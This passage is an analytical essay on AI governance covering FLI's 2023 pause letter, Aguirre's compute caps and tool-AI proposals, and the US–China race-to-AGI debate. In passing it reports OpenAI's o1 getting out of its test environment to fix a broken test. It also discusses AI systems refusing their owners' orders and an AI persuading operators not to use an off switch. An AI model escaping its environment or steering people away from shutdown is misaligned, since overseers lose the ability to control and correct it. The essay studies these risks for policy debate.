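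FLI's leaders also appear to have seen the letter partly as a test of opinion. Tallinn said in September 2023 that he had supported it to make experts' fears known, and that "we wanted to see how people responded". By then the pause had not happened, so it was convenient to describe the letter's purpose that way, but his account matches what the signatories had told the students in the spring.

### Present harms and speculative ones

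Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. They replied on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They argued that FLI's longtermism led it to spread fear and hype about imaginary "digital minds", which distracted people from harm that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the growing power of a few firms. They also argued that talk of powerful minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

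Tegmark told Reuters that a citation in the letter means only that the cited researchers endorse "that sentence". This was a poor defence, because the sentence concerns the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and the four researchers rejected that description. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another cited researcher, objected similarly. She had argued that present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and said it did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

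FLI had a better reply on the substance, saying that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive" concerns and pointing to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. The critics exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. FLI had mentioned propaganda and the loss of jobs, and had asked for liability and for watermarking, which the critics endorsed. But they were right that the pause itself would not have addressed those harms. If every lab had obeyed it, GPT-4 would have stayed on sale, and the workers who filtered its worst outputs and the artists whose work companies had taken would have been no better off. FLI's seven recommendations also did not include the critics' main demand, that companies disclose their training data and the design of their models.

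The two sides also disagreed less than either made it sound. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about present harms too, and differed from the critics mainly in being willing to sign FLI's letter to draw attention to those harms.

### Could the labs have paused?

Altman agreed with parts of the letter, and Business Insider quotes him as saying that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. FLI, however, wanted labs to stop before training. The difference matters because a company can lose control of a dangerous model after training it, even if it withholds the model from the public. In early March, someone leaked LLaMA, a language model to which Meta had restricted access, and anybody could then copy it.

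Others, including some who had signed, doubted that any company would stop. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to keep it. Perilli thought that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would not let a group of ethicists get in the way.

FLI answered that the labs only had to agree among themselves, as scientists had done before, and cited the biologists' moratorium on gene-splicing before the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The precedent shows that a voluntary halt can work. But the biologists risked losing some time and perhaps credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that paused could lose its market.

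*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Jide Alaga worked on as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, soon proposed a more practical trigger. Under this proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work of their own. They resume only when they have analysed the danger and reached agreed safety thresholds. The proposal uses a test that labs can run instead of a comparison with GPT-4, and it specifies when work may restart. The drawback is that a developer has to build a dangerous model before anyone pauses, which FLI's letter was meant to prevent.

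### Yudkowsky's refusal to sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which still campaigns for a halt, thought FLI had asked for far too little. In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called the six-month moratorium "an improvement on the margin" and said he respected those who had signed the letter. He refused to sign because he thought it understated the danger.

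The letter was about AI that competes with humans, whereas Yudkowsky was concerned with AI that surpasses them. In most fields, engineers learn from their failures and try again. He argued in TIME that this would be impossible if the first serious failure killed everyone, so the first critical attempt would have to succeed. First attempts very rarely succeed in science and engineering, and he saw no plan for making this one succeed and no prospect of being ready in a reasonable time. He feared that learning to make such systems safe might take decades. If it took thirty years, a six-month pause would provide one sixtieth of the time needed.

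Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. This follows from his premises, since even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but a reader who doubts that the resulting AI would kill everyone has no reason to accept the trade.

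FLI largely conceded the point about time, writing that the necessary measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. Koppel, who shared much of Yudkowsky's fear, signed anyway because he thought the letter aimed to get as many people as possible to support "some common ground". Broad support is probably the best argument for the modest request. Vardi, who did not think doomsday was near, could sign a letter asking for six months, but it's hard to imagine him signing one that ended "Shut it all down."

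### What happened afterwards

No developer adopted the pause, although OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training in 2026 for their own reasons. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and on 16 May he told a Senate hearing that it had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If that was accurate, OpenAI, the letter's main target, may have trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 during the proposed six months. But it did not publicly commit to the pause or let anyone verify what it was doing. Google, meanwhile, was building Gemini, which it expected to be its most powerful system yet.

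On 30 May, Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed FLI's letter signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for them to stop anything. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the statement was no more technically detailed than the FLI letter he had criticized. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day, complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

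By September FLI was saying that the letter had failed in its immediate aim but succeeded in other respects. FLI's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* says that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had if anything intensified. But FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and lists congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stricter draft of the EU's AI Act among the developments since. FLI now asked for compulsory registration of large computing resources, and for licences that companies could get only by proving a system safe before deployment. In the same release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said there had been much talk and many photo opportunities but no new laws.

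It is hard to tell how much of the political activity the letter caused. ChatGPT had reached the public only a few months earlier, and the EU had been working on its AI law since 2021. The announcement of a *Debate series* on the Effective Altruism Forum that September claimed more modestly that the letter was unlikely to stop AI development but had drawn substantial attention to slowing it down.

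A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote that more had happened than it could have predicted. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, welcomed the EU's law, an American executive order on safety testing and a declaration signed by 28 countries at a British summit, but wrote that companies had "if anything" sped up. He concluded from their behaviour that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", and this time he appealed to lawmakers. In 2023, FLI had written as if training would resume once the protocols were ready. Aguirre now saw no reason to believe that better healthcare or new scientific discoveries needed vastly more powerful and less controllable AI, and he wanted investment in narrower systems that people could control.

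## Limits on compute and a preference for tool-like AI, 2023 to 2025

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, had already made a fuller case for narrower systems. He argued that nobody should train AI to outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and that governments should prevent it by limiting the compute used for any one neural network. In March 2025 he expanded the argument into *Keep the Future Human*, adding figures for the limits, rules on liability and a longer account of tool AI. The later essay carries only his name, but he calls it compatible with FLI's official position, and the copyright line on his essay website names FLI.

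### The argument for a limit

The argument starts from a milder form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build its successors and each success attracts more money and talent. Aguirre saw nothing strong enough to slow this process, so he expected AI to reach the level of human experts and then go well past it.

He thought people would then lose control even if researchers solved the technical safety problem. A system that reliably did good would have to refuse harmful orders, so its owners would not fully control it. If it obeyed every order instead, firms and armies would hand it more and more decisions because their competitors were doing so, and would struggle to take them back. Even a single obedient system, far ahead of any other, would be dangerous, because nuclear-armed governments would see it as a threat to their existence and try to seize or destroy it.

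The point about refusal proves less than the others. A chatbot that won't help a user make nerve gas is outside that user's control, but the company that trained it can still retrain it or switch it off. The point about delegation is stronger because it depends only on competition and a system that gives good advice.

Aguirre admitted that he didn't know how far AI could advance before people lost control. He wanted to stop near the best existing systems because a company that has spent heavily to build a system will feel pressure to use it, and others may steal it. In 2023 that meant stopping near GPT-4, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. He called his proposed limits N and M, and gave as examples 10²⁵ FLOP for training a model and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running it. The second figure is the top of his range for what such a model needs to process text at human speed.

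In 2025 he proposed limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running it, which were a hundred times and ten thousand times his earlier limits. He now wanted the caps mainly to prevent superintelligence, and left AGI to liability and licensing, because he thought only a very low cap would prevent AGI. The old training limit, set at about GPT-4's level, had also become impractical because it would have outlawed products that companies were already selling. A month before the new essay, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the old limit.

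### The combination that he wants to rule out

*Keep the Future Human* includes a test for each of the three properties that define AGI in Aguirre's sense. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A system has strong generality if it can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones, as GPT-4 can. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, passes that test, as does OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, but GPT-4 does not.

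A self-driving car is allowed because it can only drive, and AlphaFold because it only predicts protein structures. GPT-4 also lacks the full combination, since Aguirre rates it as general but neither autonomous nor expert. A system that could handle a firm's accounts one month and its lawsuits the next, unsupervised and at expert level, would have all three traits.

A system that has two of the properties and could easily acquire the third is harder to classify. The test for autonomy also covers a system that somebody can easily make act on its own. Suppose a company sells an expert-level model that only answers questions. A customer gives it a web browser and writes a short program that feeds each answer back as the next instruction. The model now meets the test, and arguably it already did when the company sold it, because the conversion was so easy. Aguirre concedes in a note that developers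 may struggle to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are poor at planning, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

### Four measures

On its campaign website, Keep The Future Human, FLI describes Aguirre's four measures as politically feasible and possible with today's technology. Aguirre was more cautious about the politics in 2023, when he wrote that such a scheme was outside the bounds of discourse at the time.

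He would first require developers to report the compute used by every model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and later report totals that hardware certifies cryptographically. These totals would include more than the final training run. A company that fine-tunes an existing model would add the original model's compute to its own, and one that trains a small model on a large model's output would also count the large model's compute, so that it could not conceal a huge training run by releasing only a small model. Trials that people examined and discarded would not count. Compulsory reports would at least replace some guesswork. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so its researchers used benchmark scores to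 look for candidates.

Aguirre next proposes that governments forbid AI outputs that draw on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or that a system produces at more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. He includes the speed limit because people cannot supervise something that works far faster than they do, and he compares them to a chief executive whose entire staff works at a hundred times her speed. He would enforce both caps through the chips. A cluster could do only a set amount of work before it needed new permission, and a regulator could stop a model by withholding that permission.

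The United States would first ask companies not to start training runs above the cap, then require registration and chip controls within about a year, and then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries under an international agency. The American pause was indefinite in the 2023 version, but in the 2025 version the government would tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could come close to proving that their systems were safe. MIRI later drafted a treaty with much lower thresholds.

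Liability could start sooner, since courts would not need to wait for detailed technical standards. The law would treat a system with all three properties as abnormally dangerous, in the same class as explosives, and its makers would be strictly liable for any harm. A developer could instead face ordinary fault rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so 10²⁶ FLOP at most. Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027, so within two years many developers would have needed one of the other exemptions.

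Liability mostly applies after someone has been harmed, so Aguirre wanted licensing to take over from it. In his scheme, the requirements rise with the number of properties a system has. A safety case is a developer's evidence-based argument that a system's risk stays below an agreed level.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
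| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

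These rules are looser than the essay's conclusion that "we must not build AGI". Tier 3 allows a developer to train AGI once a national authority has approved its plan, and only the compute caps are an outright ban. Tier 3 could come close to a ban in practice, because developers must also show that the system is controllable and aligned with human values, and nobody currently knows how to guarantee either. But a government that wanted its own companies to build AGI first could accept a weak guarantee.

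### The caps in chips and days

Analysts often measure computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision (eight binary digits per number). Aguirre's conversion uses 16-bit operations, which the chip performs at about half that rate, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second. The running cap is therefore equivalent to 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips at full speed. A company training a model on those chips would reach the training cap after 10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Chips don't sustain full speed during training, and if they averaged 40% of it, the run would take about 289 days.

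The largest data centres are faster than that. Writing for Epoch AI, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, 20 runs come to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the site could reach the cap in about two and a half months. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the cap in about a week. These figures are for many separate runs, and a single very large run would probably be less efficient.

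No known training run has reached the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the limit. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles in just over five months. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when forecasters began work on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question about whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. At Epoch's estimated growth rate, somebody should have done so by about February 2026. Either the largest runs have stopped growing so quickly, or a company has exceeded the cap without disclosing it, which is possible because developers often keep the exact figures secret.

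It is harder to tell how current systems compare with the running cap. Lee's estimate implies that the largest site was already performing about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second in December 2025, which is above the cap. However, Aguirre counts only the operations that could have affected a given output. He would add together the operations of thousands of agents exchanging messages on a shared task, but not those of thousands of unrelated conversations at one site.

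Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap, as FLI had acknowledged in its April 2023 paper. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He accepts that a cap would not stay useful for long if the same were true of the most capable AI systems. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 4.3 over the 19 months from March 2025 to October 2026. A developer could then achieve with 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP what would have taken 10²⁷ in March 2025. A new training run of Grok 4's size would comply with the cap but produce a more capable system than the cap originally allowed.

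Grok 4 also shows that compute is an unreliable guide to ability. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Other companies had used a lot of compute on experiments to find better ways of training. Aguirre's accounting would leave out much of that compute, because it exempts discarded trials. His agency could respond by lowering the cap, but it might then have to ban models that people already use, which is much harder than banning models nobody has built.

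### How much tool AI could deliver

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" if governments limit companies to tool AI. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which is superhuman at its task and took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to train. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". That is a forecast, and Webb was comparing smaller models with larger ones, not tools with agents. Aguirre also recommends tool AI as a better basis for national security than a race with China to build AGI.

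AlphaFold is a favorable example because its developers could check its predictions against many known protein structures. Aguirre wrote in 2023 that developers can probably train a narrow system wherever they can measure success. Much of the work people want AI to do has no such measure. A drug company, for example, has to choose a disease, plan experiments, interpret ambiguous results and run clinical trials. Aguirre would leave the choices to scientists and give them better tools. For jobs that need more than one tool, he proposes composite systems, in which several limited models pass work to one another in language people can read. He conceded in 2023 that these might take more work to build and be less powerful than a single large model.

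Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later without AGI and that this would be a real loss. But he argues that people can still build AGI later if it becomes safe, and "almost everyone" would then enjoy the benefits, whereas they might never recover from a disaster. The exceptions are people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI would have cured. How many die depends on how much time AGI would save, and Aguirre suspects that it would save less than people hope, because even very good inventions often take years to reach the public.

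Aguirre's claim is fairly convincing for scientific research, where human experts are available and want better tools. It is weaker for routine office work, because much of an agent's value there comes from not needing supervision. Even so, he argues that workers would be better off without full automation. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek, in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs and then collapse once it can replace whole workers.

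### Why tools become agents

The usual objection to tool AI is that it would not remain a tool. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only informs people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AI that acts. For example, a program that places its own trades can finish before a human broker has read another program's recommendation. It may also learn faster, because it can place a small order and see what happens, while the program that only recommends trades has to learn from whatever data people give it.

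Gwern bases this on the claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, meaning problems of choosing actions and learning from the results. That is probably too strong, because language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, and developers train them to act afterwards. But this doesn't strengthen the case for tool AI as a policy, since a good tool already has most of what an agent needs.

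Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares add that developers may not be able to choose whether AI stays tool-like. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. They cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They also argue, more simply, that agents are spreading because users want them and selling them makes business sense.

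Even a tool that only makes plans could lead its owner to create an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan for using its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable one, so the best plan may be to let it act by itself. The owner would still have to approve the plan, but in his warning about delegation, Aguirre himself expects executives who keep receiving good advice to end up just clicking "yes, go ahead".

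Aguirre replies that governments can change what is profitable. If building an agent puts executives at risk of prison and building a tool does not, the tool may be more profitable even if it is a worse product. He also expects the compute caps to make composite systems more attractive, because companies could no longer get the same ability by training one enormous model. He would still count an autonomous system as a tool if its developer can state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. This position is less absolute than the title of his 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one*.

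To obtain that kind of guarantee, Tegmark and the researcher Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that developers should prove mathematically that an AI system has certain properties, for example that a human can always shut it down. If this worked, a company could sell an agent that its customers could still control like a tool. Aguirre acknowledges that people can so far do this only for quite short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI will help them prove more. A proof also covers only what somebody has defined. An engineer might be able to define a working off switch, but it would be much harder to specify, let alone prove, that a system will never persuade its operator not to use the switch.

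Restricting agents for a while and then failing is also risky. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers a policy of banning agents and promoting tools, but predicts that people will build agents anyway. By then the tools would be very good at planning, and the first powerful agents could use them. The post suggests that one possible conclusion is to develop agents sooner, while the tools are still weak. This is a reason to avoid a ban that is likely to collapse, but a weak argument against one that governments could maintain.

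Agents have since spread much as Gwern's argument would predict. *Week of 2026-04-26* (jdinkla, 2026), a personal digest of AI news, described the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as converging on autonomous work with software, documents and research. One blogger's summary is weak evidence, but OpenAI also promoted its new GPT-5.5 as a model for "real work". In March 2025, Aguirre could fairly write that most AI systems kept humans closely involved in what they did, but that no longer describes the leading systems.

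The market has therefore behaved as Gwern expected, but without the caps and special liability that Aguirre wanted governments to introduce, so his claim that such rules would steer companies towards tools remains untested. The rules would be more disruptive now than when he proposed them. Leading models are general, can carry out long tasks by themselves and match experts in many fields, so they probably belong in tier 3, which he designed for AGI. In 2025 that tier could have applied mostly to future systems, but now it would have to cover products that companies already sell.

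## The case against a US–China race to AGI

Aguirre's compute caps would have restrained American companies first. Critics usually object that such restraint would let China pull ahead. In 2024 several prominent people went further and argued that the United States and its allies should reach AGI before China and use their lead to set the terms for everyone else. Tegmark replied that whoever won such a race would lose control of the AGI they had built.

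### The argument for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the advantage of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's and which destroyed over 3,000 tanks while losing 31. If superintelligent systems made a century of military progress in less than a decade, he argues, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

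Aschenbrenner expected China to compete strongly once its leaders understood what was at stake. China builds power stations much faster than the United States, and he thought it could easily steal algorithms from badly guarded American labs. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that never disobey, and so rule permanently.

He took the danger of losing control seriously too. He wanted a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could use some of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months during rapid self-improvement. Once China saw that it could not win, the United States would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules on safety and nonproliferation.

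In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed a similar plan, the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the technology's benefits with any country that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead, but he called the strategy his "current guess" and thought it would take extraordinarily wise decisions. Both men put off any settlement with China until the democracies were clearly winning.

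In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission brought the idea to Congress, which it advises. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, so that manufacturers had to fill those orders first. Neither measure concerned safety. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what FLI calls superintelligence.

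All 12 commissioners approved the report, but they voted on 32 recommendations together, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them wanted this one. The Commission was still pressing for the project the following February, according to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

### Tegmark's reply, premise by premise

Tegmark (2024) had already answered Amodei in October with *The Hopium Wars*. The title uses "hopium", slang for false hope, to refer to the hope that the winner of the race could control AGI.

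He first argues that if the West adopts the entente strategy, China will almost certainly do the same in response, and both will cut corners on safety in order to win. FLI had identified the same problem among companies in 2017. The claim about cutting corners is easy to believe, but it is less clear that Western restraint would make much difference to China, since Aschenbrenner expected China to race as soon as it understood AGI, whatever the West did.

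Tegmark then argued that people would probably build AGI before they learned to control it. Forecasters had come to expect AGI much sooner, while progress on control had been slower than many researchers expected. Companies mostly trained language models not to *say* harmful things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model connected to memory, databases and other programs, and research on controlling such hybrids had barely started. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He wrote that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company with a real plan would want its rivals to have it too, so that if one of them won the race, its AGI would be under control.

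Most of this is one expert's judgement, as Tegmark partly acknowledges when he appeals to his own research group's work on AI safety since 2017. The argument about secret plans is clever but leaves out a commercial motive for secrecy. A method for controlling AGI might also make it more useful, so a company that hoped to win the race could want to keep the method secret.

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either wins. A race to AGI is a suicide race if nobody can control AGI. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also believe smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control of it. They disagree with him about how likely a loss of control is.

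He concludes from this that each government has its own reason to forbid uncontrollable AGI at home. Countries test drugs and aircraft to protect their own citizens, not as a favour to foreigners. They could regulate AI in the same way, permitting tool AI that met the standards and approving AGI only when its makers could quantify the risk. Tegmark cites the standard for nuclear reactors, a meltdown risk below 0.0001% a year. The rules would cover development as well as release, as with research that could start a pandemic. Once the United States and China had separately adopted such rules, they would have a reason to align their standards and press other countries to follow.

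This plan is attractive because nobody has to trust anybody at the start. But the comparison with drugs fails because a national ban on AGI protects a country only from its own developers. If China approves a dangerous drug, Americans can refuse to import it, whereas an AGI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten them even if they had banned AGI at home. A reader who commented under *The Hopium Wars* noticed this problem. Tegmark had quoted the line from the film *WarGames* that the only winning move is "not to play", and the reader replied that it is agreement, which is quite different.

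### FLI's answer to the Commission

FLI responded the day after the Commission published its report. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) repeated the phrase "suicide race". He warned that recursive self-improvement would proceed at a "terrifying rate" and that the resulting system might be running the financial and nuclear systems that keep the country secure. He wanted the United States to strengthen its industry, science and defence with tool AI instead.

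Tegmark was writing for people who care about national security, so it made sense to argue that AGI would threaten it. But he overstated his case. He accused the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, when its recommendation doesn't mention control. Omitting a project's main danger is a serious fault, but it isn't fraud. He also claimed that the Commission had defied a scientific consensus, and cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. But Amodei had signed that statement and still thought that careful democracies should build AGI first.

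FLI later took the argument to Congress, holding a forum on AGI and national security at the US Capitol with the Federation of American Scientists on 18 September 2025. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes the forum.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how much the decision to race depends on the probability of losing control. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from FLI. Two states each decide whether to race to AGI or abstain. Winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1, and a loss of control is worth −9 to both, whoever caused it. If both race, each wins half the time. If both abstain, each gets 0.

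Suppose the chance that AGI escapes control is 5%. A state that races alone then has a 95% chance of winning, worth 1, and a 5% chance of disaster, worth −9, so its expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5. The table gives the other results, calculated the same way.

| Chance of losing control | Both abstain | This state races alone | The rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
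| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0 | −2 | −3.4 | −2.7 |

At 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, racing yields 0.5 instead of 0, and if the rival races, racing yields −0.45 instead of −1.4. Both states therefore race and get −0.45 each, although both would have preferred that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier case of the two laboratories, and a promise alone would not stop the race.

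At 30%, a state that believes its rival will abstain prefers to abstain too, since racing alone now brings −2. But if it believes its rival is racing, it still prefers to race, because −2.7 is better than −3.4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both states racing and both abstaining are stable outcomes. Each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so verification can determine the outcome by letting a state that wants to abstain see that its rival is abstaining too.

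In this example, the game changes when the risk from AGI reaches 10%, where the payoff from racing alone is exactly 0. Above that level, the more dangerous a state thinks AGI is, the less confident it needs to be that its rival is abstaining. A state that puts the risk at 30% should abstain if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival is abstaining. At a 15% risk, that chance must be at least about 63%. Inspectors would therefore have an easier job if both governments thought AGI was very dangerous.

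The example does not quite support Tegmark's conclusion that each state has its own reason to forbid AGI. If the risk is fixed, a state that is sure its rival is racing does better to race too, unless disaster is certain. But Tegmark also argued that racing makes disaster more likely, because both sides cut corners. Suppose the risk is 30% when one state races and 40% when two do. A state facing a racing rival now expects −3.6 if it races and −3.4 if it stays out, so it should stay out whatever the rival does. In this example, that holds as long as the second racer raises the risk from 30% to at least about 38%. Tegmark's conclusion therefore depends less on AGI being dangerous than on a second competitor making it considerably more dangerous, a claim he gave much less attention.

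### Would China agree about the danger?

The game assumes that both states estimate the risk to be the same. If American leaders put it at 30% and Chinese leaders at 5%, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States is then better off racing too. This is probably the hardest objection to Tegmark's plan, because a government can't raise its rival's estimate of the risk by passing a domestic law.

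Tegmark can answer that no ruling party wants to be overthrown by its own machines. Aschenbrenner himself allowed that China's leaders might decide AI threatens the Party and regulate it heavily, though he wouldn't count on it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Chinese state media reported that Xi urged Trump in November 2026 to help "ensure that AI remains under human control". But Xi can say this without giving anything up. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has also urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that put the risk of losing control at 30% would be unlikely to encourage open-sourcing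 advanced systems. It might encourage open-sourcing today's models and still fear later ones, so China's real estimate is hard to infer from its policy.

People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose to China. A second reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought the crucial question was whether losing control is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. In the example, defeat is a modest loss of −1. If it were as bad as losing control, at −9, a 30% risk would still produce an assurance game, in which both states prefer that neither race. But each state would have to be about 64% sure that the other was not racing before it would hold back, up from 26%. Someone who fears China as much as Aschenbrenner does can therefore accept Tegmark's estimate of the danger and still favour an agreement, but will want much stricter inspections.

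Aschenbrenner thought no agreement would hold. He argued that the superpowers could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AI, he thought, a lead of a few months might be decisive, so the temptation to break a treaty would be overwhelming. This is correct if breaking the treaty means winning. But at a 30% risk in the example, a state that breaks the treaty has an expected payoff of −2, so it has no reason to do it. Tegmark's and Aschenbrenner's conclusions both follow from their own estimates of the risk, which neither had a way to measure.

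### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner's best reply to Tegmark is that a lead could reduce the risk. With a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through self-improvement for fear of China, but with two years it could stop and fix problems. In the example, if the extra time cut the risk from 30% to 5%, racing alone would yield 0.5 instead of −2.

That helps only if the problem can be solved in the time available, and Yudkowsky thought it might take decades. The government would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, and then stop, while generals and companies warned that the rival was catching up. Tegmark noted that the leading companies spend far less on control than on making AI more capable, and neither of the Commission's two measures would have changed that.

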